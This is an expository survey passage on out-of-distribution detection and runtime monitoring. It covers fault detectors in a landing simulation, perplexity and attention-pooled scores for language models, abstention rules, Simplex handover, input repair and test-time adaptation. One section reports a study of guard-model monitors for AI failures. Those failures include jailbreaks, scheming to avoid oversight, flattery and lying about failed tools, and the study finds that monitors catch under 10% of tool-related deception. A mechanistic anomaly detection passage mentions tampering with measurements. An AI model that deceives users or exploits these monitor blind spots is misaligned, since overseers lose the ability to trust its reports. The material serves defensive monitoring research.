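OOD-RL-Bench tests whether detectors notice when something goes wrong partway through a run. Mittag and colleagues used LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft using four actions. Each observation has eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt. They fitted eight detectors on 30 ordinary runs and tested them on 20 runs for each of nine faults. Every fault began at step 166 of 500. If a detector never raised an alarm after that, they recorded a delay of 334 steps, the number left in the run.

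The table gives averages over the nine faults.

| Detector | What makes a step suspicious | Gradient descent to fit it? | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | No prediction of the next observation comes close | Yes | 87.4% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Recent averages, trends or variation are unusual | No | 83.9% | 49 |
| Kernel density | Few ordinary observations lie nearby | No | 73.0% | 163 |
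| Ensemble disagreement | Several predictors disagree | Yes, if they are neural networks | 72.0% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | A network reconstructs the data poorly | Yes | 70.5% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | The data lie far from the average | No | 64.9% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Similar situations develop differently | No | 53.9% | 262 |
| CUSUM | Small deviations add up over time | No | 49.5% | 146 |

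All eight detectors work from a record of the run, such as the observations and actions, so none needs the agent's internal activations. PEDM trains several neural networks to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. It draws multiple predictions from each network and uses the smallest error as the score.

The next table lists the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. Mittag and colleagues applied the first five faults to recordings of ordinary runs and the other four while the agent was acting.

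| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Its delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Time-series features | 99.9% | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Time-series features | 99.8% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 99.9% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 99.7% | 0 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 69.7% | 323 |
| Engine command that sticks | Kernel density | 91.9% | 45 |
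| Movements that are too large | PEDM | 92.7% | 297 |
| Movements too large after one action only | PEDM | 63.6% | 334 |
| Movements that gradually become too large | PEDM | 86.9% | 326 |

The detectors found obvious sensor faults almost immediately but had trouble with faults that left individual readings plausible. A delayed reading, for instance, is a normal reading from a few steps earlier. PEDM would have to flag 85% of ordinary steps to catch 95% of the steps with delayed readings. Larger faults were also much easier to detect. PEDM's AUROC was 60.8% when movements were 15% too large and 92.7% when they were 120% too large.

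A detector with a high AUROC could still raise the alarm late. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score on held-out ordinary data, so it rarely raised an alarm until late in the run. When movements were too large, the time-series detector had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM (89.9%) but reacted after 27 steps instead of 297. When only one action produced movements that were too large, CUSUM reacted fastest, but its AUROC was 47.0%, worse than chance, so its early alarms may have had little to do with the fault.

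A detector can also look better than it is if its scores rise over time even without a fault. The Lyapunov detector had an average AUROC of 90.1% when Mittag and colleagues compared steps after the fault with steps before it. But its scores also rose during ordinary runs, where they separated later steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 81.2%. When Mittag and colleagues compared each faulty run with the same time steps of an ordinary run, the detector's AUROC fell to 53.9%. The tables above use this fairer comparison.

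These rankings come from one agent in one simple simulation. A real delay would also have been harder on the agent, because Mittag and colleagues delayed the readings only in the recording, so the agent never had to act on old information.

### Perplexity and token features

For language models, a simple OOD score is perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

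L is the number of tokens. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. Computing the score requires only output probabilities and a forward pass.

Perplexity can miss a short anomaly in a long text. If 97 tokens have a probability of 0.5 and three have a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 2.25, only slightly higher than if all 100 tokens had a probability of 0.5.

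Averaging causes a similar problem for detectors that use internal features. They usually average the feature vectors a language model produces for each token, then compute a Mahalanobis distance from the result. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this fails. Each ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both averages are close to (0, 0), so the distance can't separate ID texts from OOD texts.

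AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a direction w and gives more weight to tokens that point that way:

r = Σ a(s) · (w · z(s)), with a(s) = exp(β w · z(s)) / Σ exp(β w · z(t))

Here z(s) is the feature vector of token s, the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens t, and β sets how uneven the weights are. The detector computes r for the new text and for all the training tokens together, squares the difference, and adds up these squares over many learned directions.

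In the example, let w be (1, 1) and β be 1. For an ID text, w · z is 2 for one token and −2 for the other. Their weights are 98% and 2%, so r is 1.93. This is the same as for the training tokens, so the squared difference is 0. For an OOD text, w · z is 0 for both tokens, so r is 0 and the squared difference is 3.7. With β = 0, all weights would be equal, so r would be 0 for both texts and would again not distinguish them.

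Gradient descent fits the directions while the language model stays unchanged. Scoring a new text requires the model's internal features but no backward pass. The detector can learn from in-distribution texts alone, although training with example outliers improves it.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model that summarizes BBC news articles and on an English-to-French translation model. The table gives the average FPR95, with ID as the positive class.

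| Detector | What it reads | Summarization | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Output probabilities | 63.2% | 77.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Averaged input features | 39.7% | 80.5% |
| KNN | Averaged input features | 60.6% | 80.3% |
| Deep SVDD | Averaged input features | 27.8% | 83.1% |
| AP-OOD | Input features of each token | 4.7% | 75.3% |
| AP-OOD | Output features of each token | 16.3% | 70.4% |

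In summarization, AP-OOD had an FPR95 of 12.9% on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which resemble BBC articles, compared with 74.2% for Deep SVDD. Such articles can cause failures; in earlier work, a model trained on BBC news sometimes summarized a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

Results were much weaker on translation, where even the best version of AP-OOD accepted 70% of the outliers. Perplexity was more competitive on translation than on summarization. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a sentence has fairly few good translations, so uncertainty about the output is more likely to reflect an unfamiliar input. An article has many good summaries, so uncertainty is a weaker sign of an unfamiliar input. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity had an AUROC of only 41.7%, meaning it usually rated them as more familiar than the BBC articles.

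Both models had a single task and a known training set. Hofmann and colleagues also tried AP-OOD on a small general language model but left large models to future work, partly because it is hard to define what is in-distribution for a large model.

### OOD detectors beside guard models

Developers often run a guard model alongside a language model to classify its conversations as safe or unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether an OOD detector could catch failures that a guard model hadn't learned to recognize. Existing guard models have been trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find one they haven't seen, so Feng and colleagues trained their own guard model on about 85,000 conversations, leaving out seven kinds of failure for the test.

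They tried four types of OOD detector:

- An ensemble of five guard models uses the highest of their five scores.
- A perplexity detector uses a language model trained on the safe conversations.
- A Mahalanobis detector measures how far the guard model's activations at the last token are from those for safe conversations.
- A prompted detector asks an instruction-following model how certain it is that a conversation is acceptable.

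None of these four detectors needs a backward pass to score a conversation. The Mahalanobis detector uses internal activations, but only those of the guard model. All four can therefore monitor a language model whose internals are inaccessible, as long as its conversations are available.

Feng and colleagues add the OOD score to the guard model's own score:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no OOD examples to choose it. They set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the recall, or share of unsafe conversations caught, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model.

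| Failure left out of training | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid oversight | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
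| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both detectors raised average recall by seven percentage points. The gain depends on the threshold and was only about two points at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the prompted detector raised recall to 41.2%. The ensemble lowered it slightly, to 37.1%, because its members gave very similar scores.

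Every combination of a guard model and an OOD detector caught less than 10% of each kind of tool-related deception and of the insecure code. In one example, a tool for creating a music playlist returns an error, but the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready. Only a few tokens of such a conversation are unusual, so they have little effect on the average that the perplexity detector uses. Flattery is easier to detect because it affects many tokens.

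The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to familiar conversations. To test harmless but unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them, but adding perplexity raised the false-alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. If Swahili conversations made up 2% of otherwise familiar traffic, the Mahalanobis version's overall false-alarm rate would be about 3% instead of 1%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced the rate on Swahili to 7.6% without lowering recall. Before applying this fix, someone has to notice the false alarms and check that the conversations are harmless.

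Another option is a larger guard model. Among Qwen2.5 models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, about the same as a 32-billion-parameter one without them (36.0%). But larger models weren't always better. With both detectors, recall fell from 45.7% for Gemma 2 9B to 40.8% for the 27-billion-parameter version, perhaps because Feng and colleagues used the same training settings for every size.

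More varied training data may help as much as an OOD detector. When Feng and colleagues trained the Gemma 2 9B guard model on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh, recall averaged 52%. Some of that gain comes from similarities between the test sets, such as the two kinds of deception about tools. Recall was also very uneven, at 82% on scheming but 2% on insecure code. Developers can use both approaches together.

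### Unusual objects in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Holding back a few classes, as image benchmarks do, doesn't work well for such a model because it may have seen almost any kind of object during training. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead counts an object, even a common one, as OOD if it has little to do with the main scene or appears in an unusual form.

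OODBench measures how well vision-language models answer questions about such objects. It doesn't test whether a detector can flag them. To find suitable objects, Lin and colleagues used several models that score how well an image matches a description. In theory, this score increases with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, c) = log [p(x, c)/(p(x)p(c))]

The score is high if image x and description c occur together much more often than chance would predict. An object with an unusually low score or rank becomes a candidate OOD example. It goes into the hard group if the scoring models agree that it is OOD, and into the simple group if they disagree. People then check the results. Scoring requires only the outputs of the models' forward passes.

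The benchmark contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 hard and 22,000 simple. They progress from recognizing objects to counting and reasoning about them. Ten leading vision-language models all had trouble with these objects. However, the selection favors objects that similar models match poorly with their descriptions, which partly explains the low accuracy. An object can also be hard to recognize without being unfamiliar, though Lin and colleagues report separate statistical checks that the images differ from the training data of openly available models.

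### Unusual internal reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, even if the input and output look ordinary. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, proposed it in 2022. Suppose a model normally reports that a vault is secure because the valuables are inside, but then gives the same report because someone has tampered with the camera. A detector would compare the model's internal computation for that report with its computation for trusted ones. The detector needs access to the model's internal activations, and some versions also use gradients to trace which parts of the network influenced the output. Results so far are mixed. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger and colleagues' methods beat simple baselines on most of their four text datasets but left clear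 room for improvement. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors on models trained to make systematic errors when a particular name appeared in the prompt. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked on all the models and tasks.

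## What a system can do after a flag

After flagging an input, a system can withhold its answer, hand control to a person or a simpler program, try to repair the input, or adapt the model. The right choice depends partly on how likely the model is to be wrong, which an OOD flag indicates only roughly.

### Whether a flag predicts an error

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right. If the aim is to stop errors, even a perfect OOD detector can make wrong decisions. If an overexposed photograph of a cat is OOD, the detector would flag it even when the classifier still recognizes the cat, which puts the photograph within the scope. The detector would also accept an ordinary ID photograph of a dog that is outside the scope because the classifier mistakes the dog for a cat.

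The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs can also be arbitrary. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images, a network's accuracy fell gradually, from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. A detector that flagged every image at a factor of 2 would reject about four correct answers for each wrong one.

To measure how well OOD flags match a classifier's errors, one study simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true ID and OOD labels as its output. The study tested 54 combinations of three ID datasets, nine outlier sets for each, and two networks. The outliers were new classes, covariate-shifted images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) or adversarial attacks. On new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors in at least half of the tests, because it accepted every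 ID image, including those the classifier got wrong. It did worse on covariate shifts and attacks, where it also flagged many images that the classifier got right.

The share of a classifier's errors that an OOD detector catches depends heavily on how common outliers are. Suppose the classifier gets 5% of ID inputs wrong. With 10,000 ID inputs and 10,000 from new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. With 9,900 ID inputs and 100 from new classes, it catches only 100 of 595, or 17%.

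Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that OOD results poorly predicted which one caught the most errors. The box monitor Outside the Box had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD inputs. When they built its boxes only from training images that the classifier got right, its recall rose from 75% to 77% and its precision stayed at about 68%. Misclassified training images tend to be outliers within their class, so including them makes the boxes larger.

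A flag can be useful even when the model is right. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, agree that an OOD input isn't necessarily unsafe. For example, a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should work just as well under black ones. But engineers collect safety evidence only for the conditions they designed the system for, so they have no assurance that it will work in others.

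*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining three kinds of monitor. In a system that finds the runway during a landing, the first could check that the weather and the aircraft's position are within specified limits. The second could check that the camera image resembles the training data, and the third could look for signs that the network is making an error.

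### Abstaining when an error is too likely

If deferring a decision costs 1 and an error costs 50, answering has an average cost of 50 times the chance of error. The system should therefore defer when that chance exceeds 2%. This is an example of Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the general form for a classifier:

defer if max p(k | x) ≤ 1 − c

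Here p(k | x) is the true probability of class k for input x, and c is the cost of deferring divided by the cost of an error. In the example, c is 0.02, so the system answers only if the most likely class has a probability above 98%.

The rule only needs each probability to be on the correct side of the threshold. With c = 0.2, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody knows the exact probabilities in practice, and an error can put a probability on the wrong side. If a classifier reports 99% confidence on inputs that it gets right only 95% of the time, a system with c = 0.02 answers them, and its average loss is 2.5 times what it would be if it deferred.

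A larger problem is that a classifier's probabilities leave out unknown classes. Let e(x) be the chance of error if x is ID, r(x) the likelihood ratio p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x), and π the share of inputs that are OOD. If the classifier gets every OOD input wrong, the costs in the example lead to this rule:

defer if 49π · r(x) + (1 − π)(50e(x) − 1) > 0

With π = 1% and e(x) = 0.5%, the system should defer when the likelihood ratio exceeds 1.5. If e(x) rises to 1.5%, the threshold drops to 0.5, because less additional risk is enough to make deferring the better choice.

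Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved in *SCOD* that the best rule has this linear form. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also derives a rule that combines class probabilities with a density ratio. A system that uses only confidence or only an OOD score is therefore generally suboptimal. Franc and colleagues also proved that no method can learn the best rule from ID data alone without further assumptions. Their method supplements the ID data with an unlabeled mixture of ID and OOD inputs, which an engineer could collect during deployment.

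### Handing over to a person

Plaut proposes that an agent should ask for help when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation. In one of Plaut's examples, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter finds a vase there. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase matters, but a person could tell the robot.

One person can supervise many systems if each asks for help only when necessary, but there is a limit. If each robot asks once an hour and each request takes two minutes, one person can serve at most 30 robots. With many false alarms, one person can serve far fewer.

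Because people may also respond too slowly, Plaut suggests that the agent act cautiously until help arrives, for instance by doing nothing or following a fallback plan. Doing nothing is reasonable for a coffee robot but not for an aircraft in flight. The timing of the request matters too, as the CoinRun experiments showed. Plaut acknowledges that a misaligned agent could avoid asking for help, so the approach is meant for training cooperative agents rather than catching uncooperative ones.

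### Handing over to a verified controller

A system can also hand control to a simpler program whose behavior engineers have verified. *GURU* (2026) credits this design, called the Simplex architecture, to a 2001 paper by Sha. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists its parts as a learned controller, a monitor, a verified safe controller and a mechanism for switching between the controllers. In a typical version, the system repeats three steps:

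1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether the safe controller could still keep the system out of danger after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over.

Suppose a robot drives toward a wall at 2 meters per second, and the safe controller can slow it by 1 meter per second every second. The stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 meters. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot travels another 0.2 meters between checks, so the safe controller must take over while the wall is at least 2.2 meters away.

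If engineers can verify only half that braking power, the distance grows to 4.2 meters and the learned controller has less room to act. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this loss in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, with a system that calculates the safe region for the current conditions and can switch between several safe controllers. In path-tracking tests, the system remained safe when they introduced faults.

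The braking check works only if the robot measures the distance correctly. If a neural network estimates it from a camera image, a glass wall unlike anything in the training data could make the estimate far too high. An OOD detector can then trigger the handover to the safe controller, but safety depends on the detector flagging the image. The safe controller also needs a sensor that doesn't make the same error.

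Engineers have used this pattern, more generally called runtime assurance, in flight control and spacecraft. It can support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that the argument should rest on the monitor and the fallback, so that engineers can retrain the learned controller without redoing the argument. The paper also warns that a widely used certification method breaks this separation between the argument and the controller. An OOD detector that reads the learned network's features breaks it too, because retraining changes those features.

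Hodge and colleagues also caution that a detector that is right 99% of the time may still allow serious accidents in the remaining 1%. They add that very few papers on OOD detection report running times, and even fewer report the longest time a detector might take, although a late flag may be useless in a moving vehicle.

Neither abstention nor handover needs gradients. Chow's rule compares a probability with a threshold, and the Simplex monitor in the example compares two distances.

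### Repairing the input

A filter can sometimes remove a fault from an input. For example, a median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of the values around it. In the row 10, 11, 250, 12, 10, it replaces 250 with 11. This repairs a faulty pixel, but it would also erase a distant headlight. Lossy compression similarly discards fine detail along with some of the noise.

A repair method can't recover lost information. If blur averages two neighboring pixel values, the pairs (10, 20) and (14, 16) both become (15, 15), and the blurred values don't show which pair was there before. The method can only guess, using what it has learned about typical images.

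A generative model can try to repair a flagged input by moving it closer to the training data. *Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a diffusion model trained on the same data as the classifier. Its method, DDA, uses the original image to guide the repair. DDA treats each image separately, so it also works when images arrive one at a time or with several kinds of corruption mixed together. Methods that adapt the model often do worse in those conditions.

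*GDA* (2024) compares DDA with two other diffusion methods on ImageNet-C, using a ResNet-50. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

| Corruption | No repair | DiffPure | DDA | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 23.6% | 17.0% | 33.4% | 37.0% |
| Blur | 30.5% | 9.3% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Weather | 45.1% | 11.4% | 39.7% | 46.5% |

DDA raised accuracy considerably on noise but lowered it on blur and weather. A likely reason is that a diffusion model learns to remove random noise, which looks quite different from fog or blur. GDA raised accuracy on all three, though by only 1.4 points on weather.

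These corruptions are covariate shifts, so each image still has a correct label among the known classes. Repair can do harm under semantic shift, where the image has no such label. If a model trained on cats and dogs repairs a photograph of a fox, the result may be a convincing image of a cat, which both the detector and the classifier then accept. The system should therefore keep the OOD score of the original image.

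Knowing which kind of shift caused a flag would help, but the score usually doesn't show this. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) examined Mahalanobis, energy and other scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The scores separated outliers from in-distribution images well, but the scores for different kinds of outliers overlapped heavily.

### FOA: adapting with forward passes alone

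Test-time adaptation changes a deployed model using the unlabeled inputs it receives. TENT, a well-known method, lowers the entropy of a network's predictions by using backpropagation to adjust its normalization layers, which rescale activations. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes other methods that change the input, small added modules or all of the network's parameters.

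Backpropagation isn't always possible on a deployed device. It needs a lot of memory, and some chips have the model's parameters built in. Many deployed models are also quantized, meaning they store numbers at low precision, and the rounding has no useful gradient.

FOA avoids these problems by leaving the parameters unchanged. *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (Niu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which is designed for vision transformers. These models divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector. FOA adds three more vectors, called a prompt, to the patch vectors. The prompt has 2,304 adjustable numbers, which influence how the network processes the image.

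FOA searches for a good prompt with the covariance matrix adaptation (CMA) evolution strategy. For each batch of 64 images, it follows these steps:

1. Draw 28 candidate prompts from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Run the whole batch through the network with each candidate.
3. Shift the final features toward the average ID features, and compute the predictions.
4. Give each candidate a fitness value, where lower is better.
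5. Move the Gaussian toward the best candidates, and adjust its width and shape.
6. Return the predictions from the best candidate.

CMA uses only the ranking of the candidates, so it doesn't need a slope. If the candidates −1, 0, 1 and 2 have fitness values of 9, 4, 1 and 0, the Gaussian moves toward 1 and 2, and CMA draws the next batch from the moved Gaussian.

The images have no labels, so the fitness value has to measure something other than accuracy:

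L = Σ H(p(x)) + λ Σ (‖μ(i) − μ_ID(i)‖ + ‖σ(i) − σ_ID(i)‖)

The first sum totals the entropy H of the predictions for the images in the batch. The second compares the mean μ(i) and standard deviation σ(i) of the features at each layer i with their values on ID data. Niu and colleagues found that 32 unlabeled ID images were enough to estimate the ID values. The weight λ balances the two sums.

The shift in step 3 is a simple correction:

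new h = h + (μ_ID − μ_test)

Here h is the final feature vector, and μ_test is a running average over recent test images. If the ID average of a feature is 2 and the test average is 3, a value of 3.4 becomes 2.4.

The table gives results for the most severe level of corruption in ImageNet-C. The times are for 50,000 images on one graphics processor.

| Method | Backward pass? | Accuracy | Memory | Time |
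|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | No | 55.5% | 819 MB | 119 s |
| Feature shift alone | No | 59.1% | 821 MB | 120 s |
| TENT | Yes | 59.6% | 5,165 MB | 259 s |
| SAR | Yes | 62.7% | 5,166 MB | 517 s |
| FOA, 2 candidates | No | 59.6% | 830 MB | 255 s |
| FOA, 6 candidates | No | 62.7% | 830 MB | 740 s |
| FOA, 28 candidates | No | 66.3% | 832 MB | 3,386 s |

With 28 candidates, FOA used about a sixth of TENT's memory and was 6.7 points more accurate, but it took 13 times as long. On a network quantized to 8 bits, it still reached 63.5% accuracy, using an estimated 208 MB of memory. The feature shift alone improved accuracy by more than half as much as TENT did, with almost no extra computation.

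FOA's advantage over TENT comes from its fitness function, not from avoiding gradients. When Niu and colleagues used backpropagation to minimize the same function by adjusting the normalization layers, accuracy rose to 70.5%. CMA reached only 0.1% on those layers because they have too many parameters for it to search. When the prompt was adjusted instead, without the feature shift, CMA and backpropagation performed about equally well, at 65.4% and 64.6%.

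The method also works less well on older, convolutional networks. On a ResNet-50 with noisy images, FOA reached 22.6% accuracy and TENT 29.4%. Niu and colleagues explain that convolutions process small areas of an image separately, so an added prompt does not easily affect the whole network.

### ADAPT and FOZO

ADAPT replaces the search with direct formulas. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment*, apply it to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a text description of each class. ADAPT stores the features of up to 16 test images per class, choosing those with the most confident predictions. It then updates the mean of each class k:

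μ(k) = 0.9 · (average of the stored features) + 0.1 · (text features)

All classes share a covariance matrix, as in the Mahalanobis score. ADAPT combines the resulting Gaussian model with CLIP's original prediction and the input's similarity to the stored images.

ADAPT raised average accuracy across ImageNet and four variants from 59.1% to 66.5%. TPT, which adjusts a text prompt by backpropagation, reached 62.5%. On ImageNet, ADAPT took 71 minutes and used 0.93 GB of memory, while TPT took almost ten hours and used 4.29 GB. Part of ADAPT's gain came from more detailed class descriptions; with CLIP's standard ones, its average was 64.7%. On corrupted images, accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 28.6%.

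*FOZO* (Wang and Wang, 2026) uses the same kind of prompt as FOA but estimates the prompt's gradient with finite differences, averaging the estimates from several random directions. It shrinks the test step by 10% per batch and resets it to its starting size if the loss suddenly rises, which may mean that a new kind of corruption has begun.

The estimate is very rough because it uses only 14 directions for 2,304 numbers. Wang and Wang prove that the method can still make progress if the loss curves mainly along a few directions.

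On one continuous stream with 5,000 images of each corruption, FOZO reached 62.7% accuracy and FOA 61.3%, both with 28 forward passes per image. EATA, the most accurate of four gradient-based methods, reached 61.4% on the same stream. FOZO used 831 MB of memory and EATA 5,496 MB, but FOZO took about 11 times as long.

### How adaptation can reinforce mistakes

Lowering a prediction's entropy makes the prediction more confident, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model classifies a picture of a dog as 60% cat and 40% dog. Changing these probabilities to 90% and 10% lowers the entropy from 0.673 to 0.325 nats but makes the error worse. A model can reach zero entropy by giving every input the same label with complete confidence.

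TENT failed this way in the FOA experiments. It improved average accuracy but reduced accuracy on foggy images from 65.7% to 2.3%. Gradient-free methods can fail in the same way. When CMA minimized entropy alone, average accuracy fell from 55.5% to 44.9%. When Zhang and colleagues removed ADAPT's stored images and updated the class means and covariance from the test predictions alone, accuracy on corrupted images was 9.6%, compared with 28.6% for the full method and 25.5% for CLIP without adaptation.

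Errors can also build up over time. In many methods, a student model learns from a teacher's labels, and the teacher is a running average of the student's past versions. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that averaging only delays this buildup. Over long streams, the adapted model eventually became less accurate than the original. Keeping the teacher fixed prevented this, and the student could still become more accurate than the teacher. *CTTA-T* (2025) found similar failures on language tasks.

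Test-time adaptation doesn't always lead to collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three methods on a stream of 256 batches of corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found no lasting decline. TENT's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% the second time the noise appeared. However, a deployed system may run for far longer than 256 batches.

A collapsing model typically predicts only a few classes. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) explains that, without labels, this can be hard to distinguish from a stream that really contains few classes, such as pictures from a cattle farm. The method in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) therefore reclassifies a stored reference for each class from time to time. If a model with 1,000 classes gives 300 of the references the same label, it has probably started to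 collapse, and the system resets it. Some unnecessary resets may be acceptable, since more frequent resets improved accuracy in experiments in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*.

### Inputs from unknown classes

Adaptation can't give the right label to an input from an unknown class. If a model can output only "cat" or "dog", no prompt or feature shift will make it output "airplane". Lowering the entropy of its predictions makes it more confident in a wrong label, and *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025) notes that this also makes unknown inputs harder to detect.

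FOA's feature shift can have the same effect. Suppose ID inputs have a feature value of 0, outliers have a value of 4, and half the inputs in a stream are outliers. The average is 2, so the shift subtracts 2 from every value. ID inputs move to −2 and outliers to 2, so a detector that measures distance from the ID average of 0 can no longer separate them. Running the detector on an unadapted copy of the model avoids this.

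Some methods try to adapt only to known classes. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes one, UniEnt, that separates inputs into probable known and unknown classes. It then lowers the entropy of the model's predictions on the first group and raises it on the second. This depends on detecting the unknown inputs, so UniEnt still wrongly lowers the entropy on near-OOD inputs that the detector misses.

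The system needs labeled examples of the new class to recognize it. An engineer can use them to add the class without gradient descent, as Lee and colleagues did with the Mahalanobis score. This works only if the network's features already distinguish the new class from the old ones.
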